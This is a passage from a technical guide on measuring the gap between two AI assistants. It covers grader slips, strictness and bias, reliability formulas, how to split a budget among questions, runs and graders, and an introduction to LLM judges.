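| Lenient | 100% | 20% | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Likes B's style | 100% | 0% for A, 30% for B | 75% | 75.5% | −0.5 points |

The careless grader marks 10% of good answers as bad and 10% of bad answers as good. Youden's J is therefore 0.8, so A's ten-point lead is measured as eight points. The errors pull both assistants' scores towards 50%, and A loses more because its true score is further from 50%.

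Slips also add noise. The assistants now get different marks on 37% of the questions instead of 30%, and about a third of those differences are caused only by slips. Detecting A's lead with 80% power takes about 450 questions instead of 230, and the chance that A comes out ahead on 40 questions falls from 88% to 80%. Slips do less harm to ratings on a five-point scale, because they can go up or down. They mostly average out and leave the lead at its true size, except near the ends of the scale.

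A grader's strictness affects the assistants' scores much more than the difference between them. The strict and lenient graders' scores for each assistant differ by 20 points, but both graders put A eight points ahead. Similarly, if a grader using a five-point scale gives every answer half a point less than other people would, the lead stays the same. Strictness matters when the team needs the score itself, for instance to decide whether A is good enough to release, or when it compares this month's score with one that a different grader gave last month.

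A grader's bias toward one assistant doesn't cancel at all when the two scores are compared. The last grader in the table judges A perfectly but passes three in ten of B's wrong answers because they read well, which is enough to erase A's ten-point lead.

Whether drift cancels depends on the order of grading. Search evaluation provides good evidence of drift because TREC's files record the order in which assessors judged documents. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched these files for pairs of nearly identical documents that the same assessor had judged for the same topic, counting only pairs with at least one document judged relevant. The two judgments conflicted in 15% to 19% of these pairs when assessors chose between relevant and not relevant, and in up to 24% when they used three grades.

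In all five collections, the assessor saw the documents in conflicting pairs further apart than those in consistent pairs, and the difference was significant in three. In one of them, TREC-6, the average distance was 133 documents for conflicting pairs and 32 for consistent ones. This suggests that the conflicts were not all random slips, which would be equally common whether the assessor saw the two documents minutes or hours apart. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010), an earlier analysis of the same kind of data, found that borderline grades changed the most and that the changes noticeably affected how systems ranked.

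Scholer and colleagues also found that assessors' earlier decisions carried over to similar documents. This could easily happen with two assistants, since their answers to the same question are often alike. A grader who has just failed A's answer may fail B's without reading it as carefully.

### Splitting the answers between graders

Having two graders each mark a different assistant is a bad way to divide the work. If the lenient grader in the table marks A and the strict one marks B, A scores 80% and B scores 52%, a lead of 28 points. If they swap, A scores 60% and B scores 72%, so B appears to be 12 points better. A's true lead is 10 points in both cases, but the team could not tell from the marks that anything was wrong.

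The team should divide the questions instead, so that each grader marks both assistants' answers to half of them. A then averages 70% and B 62%, which restores A's eight-point lead. A single grader whose standards drift can cause the same problem as two graders with different standards, for example by marking all of A's answers generously on Monday and all of B's severely on Tuesday.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) show in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* that the results of a split are hard to interpret. They checked whether the YouTube videos that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cites support its claims. Three language models judged the claims, and two people labelled samples to check the models. The models agreed with Annotator 1 on 80% to 90% of claims and with Annotator 2 on 90% to 95%. GPT-5.2, one of the three, agreed with them on 82% and 94% respectively, so a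 study with one annotator could have reported either figure.

Annotator 1 may have been more lenient, since GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims as unsupported that Annotator 1 had accepted. But the annotators labelled different sets of 102 and 101 claims, and Annotator 1's may have been harder. Both annotators had labelled the same 49 claims before dividing the work. Comparing the models' labels with each annotator's on those 49 would help distinguish the two explanations.

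### What one set of marks cannot reveal

A passed on 30 of 40 questions. On average, a perfect grader would give that score if A's true pass rate were 75%, the lenient grader if it were 69%, and the strict grader if it were 94%. We can't tell from the score alone which of these rates is right.

The standard error includes the scatter from random slips, which make the marks vary more from question to question, but not the effect of strictness or favour, which push the marks in one direction. To learn about those, the team needs a second mark on at least some of the answers.

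The easiest way to get a second set of marks is to have the same grader mark a sample of answers again after a week or two, without seeing the earlier marks. This blind re-grade exposes slips and drift. For example, a grader who errs independently on 10% of answers each time will give the same mark twice on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. But a grader who misunderstands a policy will probably misunderstand it again, and one who likes B's style will still like it next week, so the comparison can be badly biased even when self-agreement is high.

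A second grader can reveal differences in strictness. In the running example, two people graded 40 of A's answers and disagreed on eight. Each passed four that the other failed, so there is no sign that either was stricter. If one of them had passed all eight, strictness would be the obvious explanation. To detect whether a grader favours one assistant, the second grader has to mark answers from both. The team can then calculate A's lead under each grader and see whether it changes. Agreement between the two graders still doesn't show that either is right.

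Small samples give imprecise estimates of agreement. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's annotators agreed on 43 of their 49 shared claims, or 88%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 94%. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of RAG Outputs*, Mangold and Hoffmann (2025) had two people rate four answers on a twelve-item questionnaire. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. It was 0.73, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.91, which ranges from poor to excellent reliability. The degrees of freedom in their test also imply that the calculation compared the twelve items instead of the four answers. If so, 0.73 measures whether the raters agreed on which qualities scored well, and is only weak evidence of whether they agreed on which answers were better.

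### Averaging several graders

If several people grade every answer, their slips partly cancel. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula for this separately in 1910:

reliability of the average of k graders = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers. If graders err independently and are equally reliable, r is also the correlation between any two of them. The formula follows from splitting the variation in one grader's ratings into a real part, r, and an error part, 1 − r. Averaging the ratings of k graders leaves the real part unchanged and divides the error part by k. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula.

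| Reliability of one grader | Two graders | Three | Five | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

In the running example, the two graders' marks have a correlation of 0.47. Their average would have a reliability of 0.64, and adding a third, similar grader would raise it to 0.72.

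Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used the formula to plan a study in which people rated the creativity of drawings by language models. In a pilot with 30 drawings, they estimated the reliability of one rater at 0.33, with a lower confidence bound of 0.21. They planned for the lower figure and calculated that they needed 12 raters per drawing to reach a reliability of 0.75. This caution was sensible, because the reliability of one rater in the full study was only 0.25. The average of 12 raters had a reliability of 0.80, as the formula predicts from 0.25.

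Averaging removes only the errors that graders make independently. If all five graders prefer long answers, their average score will also favor long answers. On pass-or-fail marks, averaging reduces the noise but doesn't restore the size of the lead. If two careless graders each measure A's ten-point lead as eight points, their average is still eight. A majority vote recovers more of the lead. If three graders each err independently on 10% of answers, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%, and A's ten-point lead appears as 9.4 points.

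### How reliable single graders are in practice

Some of the lowest reliability figures come from research on conversational recommender systems. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 124 crowd workers read 200 conversations about films and rate them on 18 qualities, such as accuracy, usefulness and rapport. Each conversation got about five ratings per quality. By the simplest measure, the reliability of a single rating was zero on 17 of the 18 qualities.

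Müller and colleagues warn against dismissing the ratings as pure noise. If one rater scores everything a point lower than another, measures of exact agreement count every rating as a disagreement, even though both raters rank the conversations in the same order. In a second model, with a separate term for each rater's strictness, the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. The reliability of the average of about five raters ranged from 0.41 to 0.69.

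Differences in strictness probably don't explain the zeros, though. The formula for the second measure still counts them as error, so the two measures should be nearly equal if raters get conversations at random. They are close only for transparency, at 0.22. The zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler model. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was between 0.14 and 0.28, which also suggests that the figures from 0.12 to 0.30 are closer to the truth.

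Those figures are still low, but the task was harder than grading most factual answers. The raters had to guess how a stranger felt about a conversation, with no documents to check. Raters should agree more when they check whether a passage supports a sentence.

The study also found a halo effect, in which raters who liked a conversation scored it well on most qualities. When one person grades correctness, support and completeness separately, the three scores may all reflect one overall impression, so a fluent answer could get a higher support score than its citations justify.

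Raters who check documents do agree more, though not as much as the raw percentages suggest. *BLUEPRINT* (Seefried, Eldegaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that searches engineering drawings and documents. One domain expert and two trained raters graded the top result that each of six systems returned for 50 queries as 0, 1 or 2.

| Pair of raters | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
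|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 72.8% | 0.36 | 58% |
| 1 and 3 | 76.7% | 0.51 | 52% |
| 2 and 3 | 77.2% | 0.36 | 64% |

Raters 2 and 3 had the highest raw agreement, but they would also have agreed most often by chance, so their kappa is well below that of raters 1 and 3. Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 1 the same as one between 0 and 2. A weighted version that penalises large disagreements more heavily gave 0.49 to 0.69, which means many of the disagreements were by a single grade. All three raters agreed on 63.8% of the results they had all graded.

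Agreement was typically between 0.74 and 0.89 on the rival systems, but between 0.42 and 0.63 on BLUEPRINT, so the grades were least certain for the system that the study was meant to assess. Seefried and colleagues attribute this to BLUEPRINT returning more borderline results, such as one of several plausible drawings. It's also easy to agree about a system that plainly fails, and the weakest rival put a relevant result first for only 18% of the queries. BLUEPRINT did so for 74%, against 49% for the best rival. This much disagreement probably wouldn't overturn a lead that large, but it might overturn a ten-point lead.

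### When the ranking survives a change of grader

People who rely on a single assessor can cite a long record in search evaluation. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether the ranking of search systems depends on who judges the documents. Three people independently judged documents for each TREC-4 topic, with 14 assessors in all, according to *Experiment 1*, a slide from a NIST talk on the study. Sanderson and colleagues put the overlap between assessors at 0.42 to 0.49, so when at least one of two assessors called a document relevant, both did less than half the time.

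Each topic had three assessors, so choosing one per topic produces a complete set of judgments, and an enormous number of such sets are possible. Voorhees ranked the systems under many of them. NIST's *Stability of Laboratory Tests* reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings, which means that only about 3% of system pairs changed order on average. The result also held when a group's opinion replaced one person's.

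Voorhees and Tice (2000), in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*, found the same stability when assessors decided whether a response answered a question, a task closer to grading an assistant. According to NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, rankings based on one judge had a tau of 0.956 with rankings based on judgments made after the judges' disagreements had been settled.

NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* offers two reasons why such different judgments produce such similar rankings. Scores are averages over many topics, and the rankings stayed highly correlated even with 25 topics. Most topics also have a core of documents that all assessors consider relevant, and search systems tend to rank these above the marginal ones that assessors disagree about.

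A team with one grader can use this defence only if its comparison works similarly, and there are a few important differences.

In TREC, "one assessor" means one assessor per topic. Different people judge different topics, so their quirks tend to average out. If one person grades all 40 questions, the same quirks affect every mark.

TREC's assessors also judge each document without knowing which systems found it, and every system that returned it gets the same credit, so an assessor's taste in writing has little chance to favor one system over another. When two assistants write their own answers, the grader sees the style of each, and taste can affect the comparison. The responses in the question-answering study were short strings of text, which left less room for style than a modern assistant's answer does.

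The comparison also needs either a large gap between the systems or graders who disagree mostly on cases where the systems don't differ. A's lead depends on 12 questions. If those are the borderline ones, agreement on the other 28 doesn't make the lead more reliable. A high tau across dozens of systems is weak evidence that graders would rank one close pair the same way, as the earlier example of 45 TREC submissions showed.

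*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer collection with 43 web queries, four grades of relevance and no description of what each searcher wanted. Eight academics regraded the documents, two people per query. Kappa between the original and new grades was only 0.11 to 0.19, but tau between the resulting rankings of systems was 0.88 to 0.90. Most of the instability involved systems that used language models or had learned from their output. Some of these often swapped places with other systems despite large differences in average score.

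Parry and colleagues also treated the new graders like search systems and scored them against the original judgments. The best combination of their grades scored 0.81 out of 1, while the leading search systems score between 0.78 and 0.80. Once a system matches the original assessor about as well as another person does, a further gain may only show that it fits that assessor's opinions better. A single assessor was therefore safer to rely on when systems were worse and differed more in quality.

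### Cheap safeguards

Most of the protections against these errors take little more than some preparation. Before grading starts, someone other than the grader should remove the assistants' names and any giveaways, such as a distinctive citation format or a stock opening sentence. Seefried and colleagues anonymised the results their raters saw, and Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender didn't tell raters which drawings came from machines. Hiding the names prevents loyalty to a product from affecting the marks, but the grader may still favour long answers, because their length is visible.

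The grader should take the questions in random order and mark both answers to a question back to back, tossing a coin to decide which comes first. Any drift in the grader's standards then affects both assistants about equally. If the mark on the first answer influences the mark on the second, each assistant is affected about half the time.

A written rubric should settle foreseeable disputes, including how to score incomplete answers, refusals, correct answers with the wrong citation, and answers that faithfully repeat an outdated document. It should also describe who is asking. Parry and colleagues' graders had to interpret the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder) without such a description. One grader imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other grader, imagining a reader with medical knowledge who wanted only the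 specific types, rejected nearly every document.

Human graders don't always follow a rubric. One of Mangold and Hoffmann's raters marked answers down for inconsistent formatting, which the criterion didn't mention, and for factual errors on a scale meant to measure only whether the answer addressed the question. Trying the rubric on about ten practice answers will expose some of these problems while the wording is still easy to change.

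A second person should then grade both answers to perhaps 20 randomly chosen questions, without seeing the first marks. Those 40 answers are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but they can show whether two people read the rubric differently. Scholer and colleagues also suggest planting duplicates, which the team can do by repeating ten answers from the start of the session near the end.

Any extra time the second grader has is best used to check the questions on which the assistants got different marks, since only these determine the lead. With the careless grader, rechecking them all accurately would reduce the number of questions needed to detect A's lead from about 450 to 280. The team should leave these checks out of its agreement figure, because slips are more common among these questions than in the full set.

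Finally, the grader should not have built either assistant. A builder knows what an answer was supposed to say and may read that meaning into a vague sentence. They may also recognise their own system's phrasing even when its name is removed. If the builder is the only person in a small team who knows the documents well enough to grade, an outsider should do the double grading, with access to the source passages. The team should then check whether its own assistant's lead is smaller under the outsider's marks.

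## Dividing a budget among questions, repeated runs and graders

A team that has a budget of 800 marks could grade both assistants on 400 questions with one grader, or on 133 questions with three. It could also use one grader and 200 questions, with each assistant answering every question twice. To choose among these designs, the team needs to know how much of the uncertainty in A's lead comes from each of three sources: the questions, the grader and the assistants' randomness.

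A team can use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, to decide how to divide its budget. The team first runs a small study with several questions and several graders, and estimates how much each source adds to the variance of the scores. It then uses these estimates, called variance components, to predict the standard error of any larger design.

### Splitting the variance

When the same grader marks both assistants' answers to a question, the question's difficulty and the grader's strictness largely cancel out of the paired difference. Three things still make it vary:

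- A is better than B on some questions and worse on others (question variance).
- Some graders favour A and others favour B (grader-by-assistant variance).
- Graders make slips, and may favour one assistant only on certain questions (residual variance).

If G graders each mark both assistants on the same Q questions, then

variance of A's average lead = question variance / Q + grader-by-assistant variance / G + residual variance / (Q × G)

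The question variance is 0.29, as in the running example. The grader-by-assistant variance of 0.0009 and the residual variance of 0.10 are made up for illustration. A grader-by-assistant variance of 0.0009 means that A's lead typically varies by about three points from one grader to another (√0.0009 = 0.03). Random slips on about 5% of marks would give a residual variance of about 0.10.

With 40 questions and one grader, the variance is 0.29/40 + 0.0009 + 0.10/40 = 0.01065, so the standard error is 10.3 points.

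| Questions | Graders | Marks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 10.3 points |
| 133 | 3 | 798 | 5.2 points |
| 400 | 1 | 800 | 4.3 points |
| 1,200 | 1 | 2,400 | 3.5 points |
| 400 | 3 | 2,400 | 3.3 points |
| 4,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 3.2 points |

With 800 marks, the team does better by asking more questions and keeping one grader. With 2,400, having three graders mark 400 questions is slightly better than having one grader mark 1,200.

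With one grader, the standard error never falls below 3 points, however many questions the team adds, because that grader's preference for one assistant affects the grades on every question. Even with unlimited questions, A's true lead would have to be over 8 points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The usual formula for the standard error of a paired gap omits this floor, so with 4,000 questions and one grader it would give 1.0 point instead of 3.2.

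The floor matters only if the team wants a result that other graders would share. If the assistant is for one lawyer and she does the grading, her preferences are part of what the team wants to measure, and the grader term drops out.

A better way to use three graders is usually to have each mark both assistants' answers to a different third of the questions. The variance is then (0.29 + 0.10)/Q + 0.0009/3. With 2,400 marks, the team can ask 1,200 questions and get a standard error of 2.5 points, lower than in either design in the table. But no two graders mark the same answer, so the team can't measure their agreement unless it adds some overlap.

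How much each component matters depends on the task. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) analysed a test of teachers' knowledge. On one of its scales, almost 60% of the variance came from teachers doing well on some items and badly on others, and very little came from the raters. On that scale, adding items would help far more than adding raters.

### Repeated runs

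A language model can give a different answer each time it gets the same question, so part of what looks like question variance is really luck in a single run. If each assistant answers every question K times, then, leaving graders aside,

variance of A's average lead = (question variance + run variance / K) / Q

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts of the variance for a very large number of model pairs, mostly on tests of mathematics and code. Run variance was typically larger, so averaging several runs can help a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the difference between a typical pair of models had to reach about 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignored the pairing, and 8 points if it used the pairing. Using the pairing and averaging over repeated runs lowered the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

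Repeated runs help most when the team can't get more questions, as with a published benchmark. Otherwise, for a fixed number of answers, new questions always reduce the standard error at least as much as repeated runs, because each new question also brings a new run. Suppose the 0.29 in our example is half question variance and half run variance, and the team can afford 400 answers from each assistant. The standard error is 2.7 points with 400 questions and one run each, and 6.3 points with 40 questions and ten runs each.

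Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. Some evaluators run the same test several times and report the spread of the scores as their error bar. In Wang's example, two models score 50 and 52 on 100 true-or-false questions, and each gives the same answers on every run. The error bars would be zero, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the models' ranking.

Wang also offers a planning rule of thumb: when each model answers each question once, the total paired variance is usually close to p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate. For assistants that score around 70%, that gives 0.21, somewhat less than the 0.29 in our example. A team with no pilot data could start from this figure, but Wang tested the rule on models answering benchmark questions, and two assistants with different search systems may differ more.

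### A measured comparison in agentic RAG

Ning and colleagues tested this trade-off on agentic RAG, in which a language model plans a series of searches before answering. They compared two ways of planning four searches. One wrote all four queries without seeing any results, while the other used earlier results to write later queries. A model then answered from five of the documents found.

Randomness enters here in two places. The model may search differently on another attempt, and it may write a different answer from the same documents. Ning and colleagues call one complete series of searches a trajectory and one answer from a fixed set of documents a read. With Q questions, T trajectories per question and R reads per trajectory,

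variance = question variance / Q + trajectory variance / (Q × T) + read variance / (Q × T × R)

Three designs used almost the same number of model tokens (the units of text that models process). The questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two equally weighted sets whose questions require combining several facts. The score was F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer.

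| Design | Questions | Trajectories per question | Reads per trajectory | Model tokens | Distinct searches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions | 446 | 2 | 1 | 34.20 million | 5,435 | 1.03 points |
| More reads | 174 | 2 | 5 | 34.14 million | 2,128 | 1.54 points |
| More trajectories | 298 | 3 | 1 | 34.39 million | 5,041 | 1.18 points |

The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than the one with five reads and 12.6% lower than the one with three trajectories. The five-read design would need about 2.2 times as many tokens (1.54² / 1.03²) to match that standard error by adding questions.

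On the 174 questions, going from one read to five lowered the standard error only from 1.67 to 1.54 points. Extra trajectories helped more. Going from one to five on a separate set of 48 questions lowered the standard error from 4.21 to 2.83 points. But by the square-root rule, asking five times as many questions, with one trajectory each, would have lowered it to about 1.9 points.

The ranking is less clear when cost is measured in money instead of tokens. The five-read design needs fewer than half as many searches as the broad design, and the provider discounts recently processed input, which favours repeated reads. If searches are free, the five-read design has 1.01 times the variance of the broad design for the same money, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 1.40. As searches become more expensive, the ratio falls towards 0.88, but the interval still includes 1, so either design could be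 better value. The comparison with extra trajectories is clearer. Asking more questions gives lower variance for the same money at search prices up to $1 per 1,000 requests.

Even with the best design, it was unclear which way of searching was better. Using earlier results improved F1 by 1.66 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 3.65, and took 3.7 times as many tokens.

This is one comparison of two search methods on two datasets, with one family of models and one search service. F1 scores were around 30 out of 100, so the results might differ for assistants that get most answers right. For the stronger of the two models, the data were too uncertain to show whether one read was enough. A program did all the scoring, so there was no grader term to limit the benefit of more questions.

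### Why temperature zero doesn't help much

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing words. Setting it to zero makes answers nearly repeatable, which seems to remove variance between runs at no extra cost.

Setting the temperature to zero mostly moves the variance between runs into the variance between questions. Suppose that A answers a question correctly in half of its runs at a higher temperature. At temperature zero it will give nearly the same answer every time, and whether that answer is right is partly luck. Repeated runs can't average out that luck, because it is now part of the variance between questions. Wang saw this shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

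Ning and colleagues found the same in a control experiment on 96 questions with the documents held fixed. Answers to the same question disagreed 14.3% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 3.4% at temperature zero, but the standard error of the comparison was nearly the same, at 2.36 and 2.38 points respectively.

Changing the temperature also changes the assistant under test. If users will get answers at 0.7, the team should test it at 0.7.

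### The case for more raters per item

For right-or-wrong labels, theory also favours more questions over more marks on each one. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to pick the better of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, using labels from people who sometimes make mistakes. They proved that, with a large enough budget, labelling more items once each gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings suggests that this also holds for small budgets.

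If each label is correct with probability q, the expected measured gap between the classifiers is 2q − 1 times the true gap. This factor is Youden's J for a labeller who is equally accurate on both categories. Taking a majority vote of three labels per item increases the factor by at most 50%, and by only 18% when q is 0.9. For the same money, labelling three times as many items once each makes the gap 73% larger relative to its standard error, since √3 is about 1.73.

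The theorem can fail if new items are expensive or if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier. It also assumes that a new, randomly chosen person provides each label, so it supports collecting one mark per answer but not having the same person give all the marks.

Researchers, mostly at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, have reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their work began with *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings, with 1,000 items and five ratings per item. Methods that used all five ratings generally estimated p-values better than methods that used only one. When the models were close, the method that kept only the first rating misestimated the p-value by at least 0.06, more than the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But the numbers of items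 and ratings were fixed, so the study didn't test whether having more raters makes up for having fewer items.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* by fitting the simulator to seven datasets, most of them about toxic, abusive or hateful language. In each simulation, model A's responses followed the same distribution as people's, and model B's were shifted slightly. They measured how many ratings a test needed to show that A was better. When scores measured the distance between a model's average response and the average human rating, the smallest sufficient budget for a medium-sized shift ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings. On six of the seven datasets, the best design used 100 raters per item, the highest number in their tables.

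In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for ratings in categories, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and compared several ways of scoring. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common response matches the majority of raters. Total variation compares the spread of the model's responses with the spread of the raters', so if 60% of people call a comment toxic, the ideal model does so 60% of the time. This table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

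| Ratings | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1 rater) | 1,000 (120 raters) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, raters in 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, changes of job | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five sets. Extra raters can make the better model harder to identify, because a majority vote corrects many of the weaker model's errors. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings, the better model had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only 41% of the time with 100 raters on each of 25 items. When the measure was total variation, the better model scored better 86% of the time with one rater per item and 82% with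 100.

Earlier studies treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) addressed this weakness in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using three datasets that record who gave each rating. In DICES, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. The toxicity dataset has 107,620 comments and 17,280 raters, and the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. D3code has 4,554 items and 4,309 raters. The researchers resampled these real ratings, either drawing new raters for each item or keeping the same raters across items.

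| Dataset | Raters in the simulation | Accuracy | Average difference between distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | New for each item | 5,000 (40 raters) | 1,000 (40 raters) |
| DICES | Same for all items | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| D3code | New for each item | 10,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity | New for each item | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity | Same within a batch | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

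Keeping the same raters within a batch raised the accuracy budget on the toxicity data from 500 ratings to 2,500. A rater's quirks affect every item in the batch, so 20 ratings from one person, such as a team's only grader, carry less information than 20 from different people.

In these tables, accuracy sometimes needs more than one rater. On the toxicity data, one rater was best for accuracy and for three related scores that also use majority votes. But on DICES, accuracy needed 40 raters, or 20 in a version where the models differed less and each item had new raters.

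### Why the two lines of research disagree

How many graders each answer needs depends mostly on what is being measured. When a question has one right answer, such as when a warranty expires, graders who disagree are usually making mistakes. The team wants each assistant's average score over many questions, and a second grade on the same answer only removes some of those mistakes. People disagree about whether a joke is offensive because they have different views, and researchers may want to know how well a model reflects those views. One rating per joke can't show how divided people are.

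Korn and Welty (2026) draw the same distinction in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They recommend more items when the goal is to match the majority vote and more raters when it is to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also concludes that the best way to allocate ratings depends on the objective.

The simulations also favour extra raters in ways that a real comparison wouldn't. Model B is a noisier copy of model A, so A has an advantage on practically every item, and a few items are enough to show it. With 1,000 ratings, the best total-variation design for the toxicity data uses 120 raters per comment and covers only about eight comments. The best design for the job-change data covers a single tweet. Real assistants each win some questions, so eight questions would be far too few to compare them. Each simulated model also gives as many responses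 per item as there are raters, so part of the apparent benefit of extra raters comes from repeated runs.

The case for more questions is therefore stronger for correctness and support. It may also apply to matters of opinion, such as whether an answer is helpful, if the team only wants an average. One rating per answer is then enough, provided the ratings come from many different people.

### Planning a study

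A pilot might use 40 questions and three graders, with every grader marking both assistants' answers to every question. The team then makes a table of paired differences, with a row for each question and a column for each grader, and estimates the components from it.

1. **Residual variance.** From each cell, subtract its row average and its column average, then add the overall average. Square the results, add them up and divide by (Q − 1) × (G − 1).
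2. **Grader-by-assistant variance.** Take the variance of the column averages and subtract the residual variance divided by Q.
3. **Question variance.** Take the variance of the row averages and subtract the residual variance divided by G.

To estimate run variance as well, the team can have both assistants answer the pilot questions several times. It then needs to know what each part of the study costs. Averaging over several runs pays when questions are expensive, and the best number is

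runs per question = √(run variance × cost of a new question / (question variance × cost of another run))

Suppose again that question variance and run variance are equal. If an expert charges $20 to write a question with a reference answer, and each run of both assistants costs $5 including grading, the best number of runs per question is √(20/5) = 2. Two runs per question give about 10% less variance than one for the same money. If users' questions are already available and need no reference answers, one run is best.

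The estimates from a pilot are rough, especially for the grader term, because three graders give only three column averages. If the true figure is 3 points, as in our example, about half of such pilots would give an estimate of zero or below, and about one in forty would give one above 10 points. A pilot that finds no difference between graders is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

Run variance is also hard to estimate from a few runs. When Ning and colleagues went from two runs to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%, and the share due to runs rose from 16.5% to 55.0%. Their simpler square-root forecast, which ignores the variance components, predicted the precision of the three main designs about as well as a forecast that used them.

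Since the components are so uncertain, the team should check how its design would perform under several plausible values. With 400 questions and 800 marks, the standard errors are:

| Typical variation in A's lead between graders | One grader marks everything | Three graders share the questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 3 points | 4.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 6 points | 6.8 points | 4.7 points |

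Splitting the questions among several graders greatly improves precision if they grade differently and doesn't reduce it if they agree, so a team that can find three competent graders should use them even if its pilot shows no difference between them. If the team can afford only a few hundred human marks, it may do better to have an LLM grade the answers and use the human marks to check it than to follow any of these designs.

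## Building an LLM judge

Comparing A and B on 400 questions takes 800 marks. If a person needs three minutes to check an answer against its sources, that is 40 hours of work. The marks are out of date as soon as someone changes either assistant, and many teams change a prompt or a search setting every week. A language model can mark 800 answers quickly for a few dollars. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives a list price of $2.50 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that price, if the model reads 3,000 tokens per answer, including the sources, reading all 800 costs $6.

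Building an LLM judge means deciding what it grades against, what form the grade takes, whether it sees one answer or two at a time, and which model or models to use. Each choice makes some errors more likely and others less likely.

### From MT-Bench to TREC Auto-Judge

Norman and colleagues trace LLM judging to two projects from 2023, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. MT-Bench includes 2,391 comparisons in which human experts judged two chatbot answers, and researchers still test new judges on it. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) lists RAGAS (2023) and ARES (2024) among the early tools for evaluating retrieval-grounded assistants. RAGAS prompts a general-purpose model to check whether an answer follows from the retrieved text and addresses the question. ARES instead trains a smaller model to judge, using a small amount of data.

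Since 2003, TREC assessors had graded long answers by writing lists of nuggets and checking each answer against them, but this is slow. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *The Great Nugget Recall* that an assessor took about 2.5 hours to write the nuggets for one question, or one hour when editing a machine's draft. The 2024 RAG track received 146 sets of answers to 301 questions, but the assessors fully graded only 45 sets on 56 questions. Pradeep and colleagues therefore built AutoNuggetizer, which uses GPT-4o to write the nuggets and check the answers for them.

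Other TREC tracks adopted different judges, and *TREC Auto Judge*, which describes a new task for 2026, notes that there was little evidence for these choices. In this task, participants submit judges instead of assistants. The judges receive anonymised answers from two other TREC tracks and predict a score for each system. Once people have graded the same answers, the organisers rank the judges by how well their predictions match the human results and study where they failed. Participants must submit the predicted scores before the human grades exist, so no model can have seen those grades in training.

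TREC Auto-Judge released its test data on August 26, 2026 and extended the deadline to October 14. The human assessments will follow the TREC conference in November. Participants can also submit their judge as software, so the organisers can rerun it on new answers or on documents they have altered to mislead it.

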